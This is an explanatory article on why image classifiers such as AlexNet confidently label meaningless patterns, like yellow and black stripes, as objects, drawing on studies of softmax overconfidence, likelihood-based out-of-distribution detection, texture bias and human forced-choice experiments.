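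4. The softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 100%.

With two classes and a logit gap of $0.5\alpha$, the confidence in the leading class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5\alpha}}$$

The classifier's confidence rises from 62% at a scale factor of 1 to 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even though scaling only makes the input's numbers larger and leaves its pattern unchanged.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie exactly. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common adjustment, only means that the input must be scaled further to reach the same confidence. If the constant is 10, the two-class example reaches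 99.3% at a scale factor of 100. Because confidence still approaches 100%, no confidence threshold below 100% can reject all such inputs.

Softmax alone does not lead to this result. An RBF network, the kind with no errors on noise in the earlier table, computes each logit from distances to stored training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

When an image is far from all training examples, every term shrinks towards zero, so the logits become equal. The softmax then gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$, or 0.1% with 1,000 classes. The classifier still has no label for "unknown", but its low confidence makes the image easy to reject.

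Goodfellow and colleagues found that a shallow RBF network had a mean confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Deeper versions with enough of this distance-based behaviour to resist adversarial examples did not fit their training data well. Linear units are easier to train and transfer better to new photographs of known classes, but they also respond to inputs far from any photograph.

### Pixel values have limits

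The theorem depends on $\alpha$ becoming large, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually written as 0 and 1. The yellow bars are already bright, so multiplying their values by 10 would not produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, so it cannot by itself explain why a classifier is certain about a striped picture with pixel values in the normal range.

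They also ran experiments with networks trained on four sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers. In one experiment, they multiplied random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. They then set every value above 1 to 1 and checked whether the confidence was still above 95%. In another, they started from smoothed noise and searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel value that raised the confidence. The table shows the results for ordinary training.

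| Measure | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Clipped images with over 95% confidence | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Mean confidence on smoothed noise | 46.3% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Mean confidence after the search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clipped images are valid pictures, and nearly all of them still got very high confidence. This is an experimental finding that does not follow from the theorem, because clipping moves an image off its ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about 88% of the values at full brightness, so the image is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots.

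The search results fit the idea of oversized decision regions. The pictures had no structure resembling a digit or an object, but when one was paired with a real CIFAR-10 test photograph, the photograph received the higher confidence in only 3.5% of pairs. The networks tested were small, with 10 or 100 classes. High-confidence static also exists for AlexNet's 1,000 classes, but it seems harder to find, since the 2014 search mostly failed to produce it.

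Hein's group also trained networks to be uncertain about noise. On MNIST, this raised the median factor from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, which moved the effect far outside any realistic range but did not eliminate it.

The theorem also applies only to certain architectures. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses that it is about ReLU networks and warns that people often overstate such results. Even AlexNet does not strictly meet the conditions, because some of its layers also divide activations by a measure of their neighbours' size. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread, so values in later layers do not keep growing as the input grows. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from the training data.

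A classifier can still be nearly certain when normalisation layers limit its logits. ViT-B/16 contains many of these layers, and Gupta and colleagues still found near-certain fooling images for almost all of its classes. Stripes in particular raise the bus logit because of the features the network has learned, including local texture. The size of a region doesn't determine which pictures fall inside it.

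### Modelling the image itself

A generative model might supply the information that a classifier lacks. It learns the joint probability $p(y, x)$ of labels and images, and summing over the labels gives $p(x)$, the probability of the image. In the two-class Bayes example, $p(x)$ is the denominator, about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ for the stripes. With likelihoods of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-5}$, it would be about 0.005. Dividing by $p(x)$ removes this difference, but a system that kept $p(x)$ could treat the label "school bus" as unreliable whenever $p(x)$ was low.

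Nguyen and colleagues proposed this but could not test it, because the generative models of the time did not work well on images as large as ImageNet's. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop and tests it with newer models.

Nalisnick's group used Glow as their main model. Glow is a normalising flow, which turns an image into a list of numbers by reversible steps and can compute $p(x)$ exactly. Here $p(x)$ is a probability density, which can exceed 1, and researchers usually call it the likelihood of the image. The group report it in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

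| Glow trained on | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

Both models assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A system that rejected images with low $p(x)$ would reject dogs and trucks before house numbers.

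PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel after another, and variational autoencoders, which work through a compressed description of the image, showed the same reversal as Glow. So did models trained on faces or on ImageNet. The house numbers were more probable than the training photographs throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging five Glow models did not help either. The reversal did not occur in the other direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

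The CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour. They scored 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for real test photographs, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A picture of yellow and black bars is also mostly flat colour, so such a model would probably give it a high likelihood and fail to flag it as unfamiliar.

### Why unfamiliar images get high likelihoods

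Nalisnick's group attribute the reversal to variance, or how widely the pixel values spread. The house-number images have roughly the same mean values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but a smaller variance in all three colour channels. If a model has fitted a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 to its training data, the average log-density is −1.42 on that data but −1.04 on new data with the same mean and a quarter of the variance, because more of the new data lies near the peak. The group derived a similar formula for a simplified Glow, and it predicts the reversal whatever the model's weights are. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both kinds of image, as the formula also predicts.

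In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found a case that variance cannot explain. They added very faint noise to the house numbers. The pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the house numbers should have remained more probable. Instead, their likelihood fell below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or under two brightness levels out of 255.) Nalisnick's full derivation covers only the simplified Glow, so the test mainly counts against variance as a general explanation.

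Another explanation comes from high-dimensional probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence almost never occurs, because vastly more sequences have around 60 heads. These make up the typical set, the outcomes that together hold nearly all the probability. Similarly, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations (the square root of 3,072) away from it. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this to explain how unfamiliar images can get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. The flat-coloured images would then correspond to the sequence of 100 heads.

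This suggests a different rejection rule. Nalisnick and others proposed accepting inputs only if their likelihood is close to the usual value for the training distribution, so that a likelihood can be too high as well as too low. For a single image the rule is

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over that distribution and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. *LACToS* (2026) reports that such typicality tests detect unfamiliar images better than plain likelihood does, especially in high dimensions. They can still miss an unfamiliar image whose likelihood happens to be near the usual value. A Glow trained on ImageNet, for instance, gave CIFAR-10 photographs only modestly higher likelihoods than ImageNet's own.

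*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises the dispute over whether the typical set is the cause. It cites work that instead attributes the problem to estimation error, meaning that the models have learned the wrong densities for such images. It also describes a third proposal, that some unfamiliar images lie on low-dimensional surfaces where the density is high but the total probability is negligible.

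Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that the models themselves contribute a good deal. The researchers ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models, then compared these rankings with one that put the images with the smallest JPEG files first, as a rough ranking by simplicity. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, and 0.76 for a diffusion model. The main exception was DINOv2, whose ranking was almost unrelated to most of the others on these small images but agreed with them on ImageNet photographs.

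They then retrained some models on a single image, the visually complex training picture with the lowest likelihood. Glow still ranked the test images much as before, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. For iGPT, which predicts pixels as a language model predicts words, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.96. PixelCNN++ lost its old ranking, with a correlation of 0.13. Even before training, Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with that of the fully trained model. A model trained only on a complex image cannot have learned from it that simple images are common, so the preference for simple images in Glow and iGPT must come largely from the architecture and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues describe why these produce the preference as an open problem.

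### Likelihoods of features

Several recent papers still model probability, but of an image's features instead of its pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood is not inherently flawed. They ran images through pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and used a diffusion model to estimate how probable those features are. With these estimates, they detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best existing methods.

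The choice of space matters because the rule "reject low $p(x)$" assumes that all images are equally likely under "something else". In the Bayes example, "something else" had its own likelihood for the stripes, and the ideal score compares an image's likelihood under the known classes with its likelihood under "something else". *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that density alone gives the best possible AUROC if the unknown inputs are spread uniformly. But inputs spread uniformly over pixel values would nearly all look like static, not like tractors, foxes or house numbers. The assumption may be closer to the truth for features, depending on the encoder.

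*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), however, concludes that generative models are not a principled solution to detecting unfamiliar images. It compares flow models of different sizes, trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10, and finds no strong link between how well a model fits the faces and how well it detects the other images. It also reports that a diffusion transformer, a much newer kind of generative model, can fail badly at the task. The good results of Ding and colleagues are compatible with this conclusion, since their encoders had learned useful distinctions from other data before the density model was added.

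Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, gives another reason to think that detecting unfamiliar images depends largely on the features. His method compares each image with a stored collection of familiar ones and disturbs it more strongly the less similar it is, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images still had lower likelihoods than familiar ones when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, so the information about familiarity must have come from the comparison with stored images.

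*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still listed the reversal as a limit on the reliability of likelihood scores. Its method uses many likelihood values from inside the model instead of one overall number, and it tests images in batches. A batch test can reveal that a camera has started sending unfamiliar pictures, but it isn't designed to judge one striped image among a thousand ordinary photographs.

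## Why a pattern of stripes can stand in for a bus

Yellow and black bars get the label "school bus" rather than "ostrich" because of the features the network uses to recognise a bus, not because its decision regions are oversized. Training favours any feature that separates the listed classes from one another.

### What training rewards

School buses in North America are yellow, usually with black rails along the sides. Suppose that 80% of the school bus photographs in a training set show yellow beside dark parallel bands, and only 0.1% of the other photographs do. Wheels appear in 95% of the bus photographs, but also in 10% of the others, because cars, tractors and bicycles have them too. With these invented figures, seeing the yellow and dark bands multiplies the odds of "school bus" by 800, while seeing wheels multiplies them by only 9.5. The bands are therefore far more useful for telling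 a bus from the other 999 classes, even though a person describing a bus would probably mention the wheels first.

Training also has little effect once the network's answer is right. In its simplest form, gradient descent responds to a photograph with feature values $v$ by changing the weights of class $k$ by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,v$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and $p_k$ is the network's current probability for class $k$. If a bus photograph gets 60% for "school bus", the bracket equals 0.40. Once the bands alone raise the probability to 99%, the bracket equals 0.01, and the same photograph changes the weights one-fortieth as much. It adds hardly any weight to the visible windows or wheels. Photographs that don't show the bands, such as a bus seen from the front, still cause larger changes, so the network also learns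 other signs of a bus. But the training loss does not require these signs to occur together.

Missing parts don't count against a class. In AlexNet and ResNet-50, a ReLU keeps the last layer's feature values from going below zero, so an absent feature has a value near zero and adds almost nothing to the logit. If the bands add 9 to the bus logit, the windows 3 and the wheels 1, and the logits of the other 999 classes stay at zero, a real bus scores 13 and gets a probability of 99.8%. The bands alone score 9 and still get 89%.

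### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether people and neural networks rely on shape or texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in 16 categories that include cat, elephant and truck but not bus. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Four networks labelled the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 labels onto the 16 categories.

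| Who labelled the images | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Researchers use the term "texture bias" for this tendency to rely more on repeated local patterns than on overall shape. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks. AlexNet, the network in the school bus experiment, had the weakest texture bias of the four, so a classifier doesn't need an extreme bias to label stripes as a bus.

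One of the group's examples is similar to the case of the striped image. ResNet-50 labelled a patch of elephant skin, with no outline, trunk or legs, "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. It labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with only 71.1% confidence.

The group then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local patterns no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Shape determined 81% of its choices, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. Since the architecture was the same, the bias must come largely from the training images. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) similarly reports that networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture when trained on images in which the two conflict. They rarely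 conflict in ordinary ImageNet photographs, because a cat's fur and its outline nearly always point to the same label.

### Evidence from small patches

A network can get good results on ImageNet without combining the parts of an object at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 called BagNet. It examines each small patch of an image separately, computes how strongly that patch supports each class, and averages the results:

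$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_k(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ patches and $e_k(x_i)$ is its evidence for class $k$. Rearranging the patches would not change the average.

BagNet's five most probable labels included the correct one for 87.6% of test photographs when it used patches of 33 by 33 pixels. The figure was 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about as good as AlexNet, and Geirhos's group measured 70.0% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On the photographs repainted as paintings, a BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored only 10.0% even after training on them, so repainting removes most of the local evidence.

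Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would. For the same reason, an image filled with stripes can score higher as a school bus than a photograph of one. Suppose a patch with a yellow and black edge gives 20 points of evidence for "school bus", any other patch gives 2, and all other classes get zero. If the bands cover 30% of the patches in a real bus photograph, the average gives a bus logit of 7.4 and a confidence of 62%. If they cover every patch, the logit is 20 and the confidence exceeds 99.99%. Averaging would also fit the small drops in AlexNet's confidence when Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element.

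The patches that BagNets rely on are often accidents of how people took the photographs. Anglers like to hold up the tench, a large fish, for the camera, so fingers in front of a greenish background are strong evidence for "tench". Text is the main evidence for "book jacket", so BagNets also give that label to T-shirts with writing on them.

BagNets reach high accuracy using only local evidence, but ordinary networks could still work differently. To check, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that preserved local patterns but destroyed the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also covered parts of images, separately and together. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart had nearly independent effects on the logits, as they would in a BagNet. Deeper and more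 accurate networks combined information from distant parts more, so the BagNet calculation describes them less well.

Some classifiers need even less than a patch. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 stay confident when a mask hides 95% of the image. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that leaves about 51 pixels, in which people can't make out anything relevant. They call this overinterpretation, meaning a confident decision that no meaningful feature supports, and report it for ImageNet networks too. Unlike an adversarial alteration, the mask leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Those pixels contain real statistical regularities of the benchmark, which are enough for high accuracy on its test images, so testing on images from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem.

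### Textures that nobody optimised

The 2014 search did not settle whether a network also gives confident labels to patterns that nobody selected to produce them. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tested this in *Err on the Side of Texture* by showing ImageNet networks 362,880 pictures of textures.

Hoak and McDaniel (2024) made the pictures for *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Each prompt contained one of 56 texture words, such as "striped", "waffled" or "scaly", and could also specify a style, a layout and a colour. They generated the pictures without using a classifier, so the pictures can't have exploited weaknesses of a particular network.

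ResNet-50 labelled more than 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, with confidence above 96%. Seven other convolutional networks gave similar results. The 7% figure is closer to an error rate than any number from the 2014 search, because Hoak and colleagues fixed the set of images in advance and counted all of them. But some of the labels are reasonable, so it isn't the share of fooling images. "Waffle iron" is a fair answer for a waffled surface, and Hoak and colleagues do not report how many of the confident labels people would accept. Stable Diffusion also sometimes draws objects when the prompt asks for a texture. Hoak and McDaniel filtered such pictures, nearly uniform ones and poor matches to the prompt out of a later version of the dataset, which has 246,285 images.

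To find out which textures lead to which labels, Hoak and colleagues defined the texture association value (TAV). They counted how often the network gave label $j$ to pictures of texture $i$, and combined four numbers based on these counts:

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = P(j \mid i)\,(1 - H_i)\;P(i \mid j)\,(1 - H_j)$$

$P(j \mid i)$ is the share of pictures of texture $i$ that get label $j$, and $P(i \mid j)$ is the share of pictures with label $j$ that show texture $i$. The entropy $H_i$ measures how widely the labels for texture $i$ spread over different classes. $H_j$ is the same measure for the textures that get label $j$. A high value therefore requires that the texture usually gets the label, that other textures rarely get it, and that neither the texture's labels nor the label's textures spread widely. The entropies have to lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise $1 - H$ could be negative.

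Take two textures with 100 pictures each and three labels, with invented counts:

| Texture | Chime | School bus | Bib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Dotted | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| TAV with "striped" | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

"Bib" is given to three times as many striped pictures as "school bus" but has a lower value, because most pictures labelled "bib" are dotted. All the pictures labelled "school bus" are striped, but its value is still only one-sixteenth that of "chime", because so few striped pictures are labelled "school bus".

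### Which stripes lead to which label

School bus is not among the strongest associations between textures and objects that Hoak and colleagues chart for ResNet-50. The labels most closely tied to "striped" are chime, solar dish, radiator and pencil box, in that order, and the pairing of "striped" with chime ranks sixth overall. The charts for the seven other networks don't list school bus either, although they add objects such as grilles and window shades.

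Hoak and McDaniel (2024) used photographs instead of synthetic pictures in an earlier study, *Explorations in Texture Learning*. They ran 5,640 photographs of 47 textures through ResNet-50, which labelled 38.1% of the striped ones "zebra", 16.9% "tiger" and 9.3% "velvet". Some of these photographs may show actual zebras, which would make the label correct. School bus was not among the three most common labels for any of the 47 textures. For "banded", perhaps the closest word for broad bars, the most common label was "shower curtain", at 14.2%.

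Other ImageNet classes have stripes too, so stripes in general are not evidence for a school bus. Chimes and radiators have narrow, evenly spaced parallel parts, and zebras have curved black and white bands. Bees have yellow and dark bands, so colour alone would not single out a bus. The bars presumably need roughly the right colours, width and straightness together, and the 2014 search could adjust all of these until the confidence rose.

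The synthetic pictures could hardly have revealed such a combination, because none of Hoak and McDaniel's prompts asked for yellow with black. Each prompt contained at most one colour term (red, green, blue, yellow, black-and-white, pastel or neutral). With about 6,480 pictures per texture and eight colour options, including no colour term, roughly 800 striped pictures came from prompts with the word "yellow". Even if ResNet-50 had labelled a quarter of these "school bus", they would have made up only about 3% of all striped pictures.

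None of the three texture studies reports a test of plain yellow and black stripes. Such a test would be easy to run, since a short program can draw bars in any colour, width and direction and record the bus logit for each. It could show how wide a range of stripes the classifier treats as bus-like, which affects how often a real camera would capture them. If the classifier responded only to horizontal bars of one width, this would rarely cause trouble, but if it responded to most yellow and black patterns, those would include warning tape and road barriers.

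### Textures in real photographs

Hoak and colleagues also argue that texture explains many mistakes on real photographs. They used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ImageNet models tend to mislabel with high confidence. ResNet-50 gets none of them right. In more than 90% of these photographs, the texture their method identified differed from the one most common for the true class. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher when the method found the usual texture for the class.

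The method weakens this argument because it doesn't measure texture independently of the network's answer. It compares the network's output probabilities for a photograph with the association values for each texture, and picks the texture that matches best. A wrong label therefore tends to produce a "wrong" texture. If ResNet-50 labels a picture of a lizard "honeycomb", for example, the best match will probably be a texture tied to honeycombs, whatever the picture contains.

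In a partial check, ten graduate students saw ordinary ImageNet photographs with four texture words each, and chose the same word as the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method therefore detects some visible texture, but the check did not cover the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A. This problem does not affect the count of 25,000 confident labels, because Stable Diffusion's prompts determined the textures in those images.

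### Disputes about texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) challenges the claim that networks prefer texture to shape. It criticises the cue-conflict images because the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. The textures also contain pieces of outlines, so a "texture" answer may partly depend on shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

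Burgert's group removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. Cutting a photograph into a coarse grid and shuffling the pieces destroys an object's overall shape but leaves many of its parts intact. A finer grid breaks up the parts too.

| Information removed | Method | Accuracy ResNet-50 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smoothing that preserves strong edges | 80% |
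| Overall shape | Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid | 83% |
| Shape of parts | Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid | 28% |

Twenty people did the same task and kept 76% of their accuracy with the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, not on texture.

This conclusion is compatible with a network labelling stripes a school bus. The smoothing filter removes fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, so broad yellow and black bars would largely survive it. Whether the edge between two bars counts as texture or local shape is mostly a matter of definition, and the evidence is local either way. The 83% in the table supports the BagNet account, since the network still recognised most objects after their parts were shuffled. The experiment also measures which information a network needs to recognise ordinary objects, whereas a fooling image only has to contain enough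 information to produce the label. Texture can be enough even if the network does not need it for most photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws a similar distinction for cue-conflict images, which show which cue dominates when cues disagree, but not how much everyday recognition depends on that cue.

The cue-conflict percentages may also exaggerate the difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, let convolutional networks choose among all their labels for these images. On average, the top label matched the shape for only 4% of the images and the texture for 21%. Restricting the labels to the benchmark's own classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%, because the networks then had fewer wrong labels to choose from. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how rarely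 a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images, each showing either a clean shape or a clean texture. Convolutional networks correctly named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The ten shape classes are different from the ten texture classes, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the classes are. Still, the 63% is strong evidence that texture alone can be enough, and it comes from a study that set out to correct the earlier claims.

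A network's dependence on local evidence varies with its training. In the shuffling experiment, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, compared with 28% for the basic version, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. According to Hoak and colleagues, Hermann's group found that random crops during training were the most likely cause of a stronger texture bias. A random crop of a bus photograph may show only a yellow panel with black rails, but it keeps the label "school bus".

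Burgert's group also list vision transformers among the architectures that can reduce dependence on local shape, and found that models trained on images paired with text came closest to people. But a network that uses shape more as people do can still be easy to fool. The scattered dots that fooled Gupta and colleagues' vision transformer contain neither the texture nor the shape of the object.

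## How people label the same images

Few people would call a picture of yellow and black bars a school bus unprompted, but AlexNet had to output one of its 1,000 labels. Its mistake could mean that it responds to different features than people do, or only that it had no way to answer "none of these". Requiring people to choose from a fixed list of labels too helps to distinguish these explanations.

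### Guessing the machine's label

Nguyen and colleagues described their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without collecting any data from people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that claim in eight online experiments, five of which used images from the 2014 search. They recruited 200 people for each of these five. In most of them, they told participants that a machine sometimes labels pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its label.

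In the first experiment, participants saw 48 CPPN images one at a time, each with two labels. One was AlexNet's label for the image, and the other was picked at random from the labels of the remaining 47. The second experiment replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, for example "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. In two further experiments, participants saw all 48 labels at once. In one they were asked for the machine's answer, and in the other they were asked "What is this?"

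The last of the five used eight static images. Participants saw a label such as "robin" next to five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that matched best.

The table shows how many participants and how many images matched AlexNet's labels more often than chance. It also gives the average agreement, calculated from the public data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

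| Task | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

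The first two columns of percentages make the agreement look stronger than the averages do. With 48 labels, a participant who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, and so did half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance under this rule. On average, people matched AlexNet on about five images, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half. Still, random guessing would average only one match, so the images must contain some information that people can use.

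People also got better at matching the static images as the trials went on, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that familiarity helps. Elimination may explain part of the improvement, because the same eight images stayed on the screen throughout and anyone who had matched a few correctly had fewer left to choose from.

### What a forced choice measures

A person who has to pick from a list is also a closed-set classifier. Suppose someone rates the striped picture's resemblance to a school bus, a taxi and a bee as 3, 2 and 1 out of 10, and would only call something a bus at 7 or more. If forced to choose, they pick "school bus", even though they don't believe the picture shows one. They would make the same choice for a real bus rated 9, 2 and 1. Like softmax probabilities, the choice shows which label fitted best but not whether it fitted well.

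Zhou and Firestone make a similar distinction between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They suggest networks might make the same distinction if their output allowed it. But none of the experiments let people make it either. Even in the "What is this?" version, they went on to ask people, "If you had to pick a label for it, what would you pick?"

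They also suggest that AlexNet's high confidence may be less different from human judgement than it seems, because a softmax over the participants' votes could produce high confidence too. But the same weak preference can produce high or low confidence, depending on how the votes are scaled. If 30 of 100 people choose one static image and 10 choose each of the other seven, a softmax over the vote counts gives the favourite more than 99.99%, while a softmax over the shares, 0.3 and 0.1, gives it 15%.

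Forced choices can reveal knowledge that people can't report. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied audio clips that speech-recognition software accepts as commands but that people reportedly hear as noise. In earlier research, nobody could transcribe such clips. Given two options, however, listeners could tell a clip from the same clip played backwards, and they could solve simple sums posed in this kind of audio.

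A forced choice can reveal an influence that people don't notice. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which people saw two subtly altered copies of a photograph, for example of a vase, and had to say which was more "cat-like". Neither looked anything like a cat, and participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Yet *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alterations influenced human perception. Choosing a label more often than chance is therefore poor evidence that someone recognises the object.

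Some people reject artificial images when the answer format allows it. In *Controversial stimuli* (2019), participants rated images, some of which the researchers had generated to make neural networks disagree. In pilot runs, a minority rated every image that wasn't natural as zero on every scale, meaning no hint of any object. The researchers considered this reading of the task too conservative, but in an open-set test it would be the correct response to a picture with no object in it.

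### Changing the labels and the images

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out what the agreement depends on. In the first, they showed people ten of the 48 CPPN images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones. For another group, the researchers replaced the random labels with three that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network labels an image of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and this group's other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

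People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random labels and 28.5% of the time when they were competing ones (chance is 25%). The network gave its label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 labels available, including the competing ones. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the visible features let people narrow the answer down to a group of labels, but not to the one the network outputs.

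In the peer reviews published with the study, Firestone objected that the researchers had chosen well-fitting labels by eye, so it was unsurprising that other people liked them too. He also pointed out that he and Zhou had never claimed that people would rank the network's label first out of 1,000. Both objections seem fair, but the experiment still shows how much the 74% in the original study depended on easy alternatives.

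People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. Nguyen's group had evolved five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the named object. New participants then labelled these images, choosing between the network's label and three random ones. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network's confidence was equally high for both. If the network had learned roughly what people mean by "penguin", any image it confidently labelled a penguin should have contained something penguin-like.

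When people chose among ten labels, they agreed with the network on about 26% of the images evolved against ImageNet networks, but agreement was close to the chance level of 10% for images evolved against digit classifiers. The researchers also used a gradient method to make static images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled with more than 99% confidence. When asked which of three such images matched a label, people did no better than chance, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any individual image.

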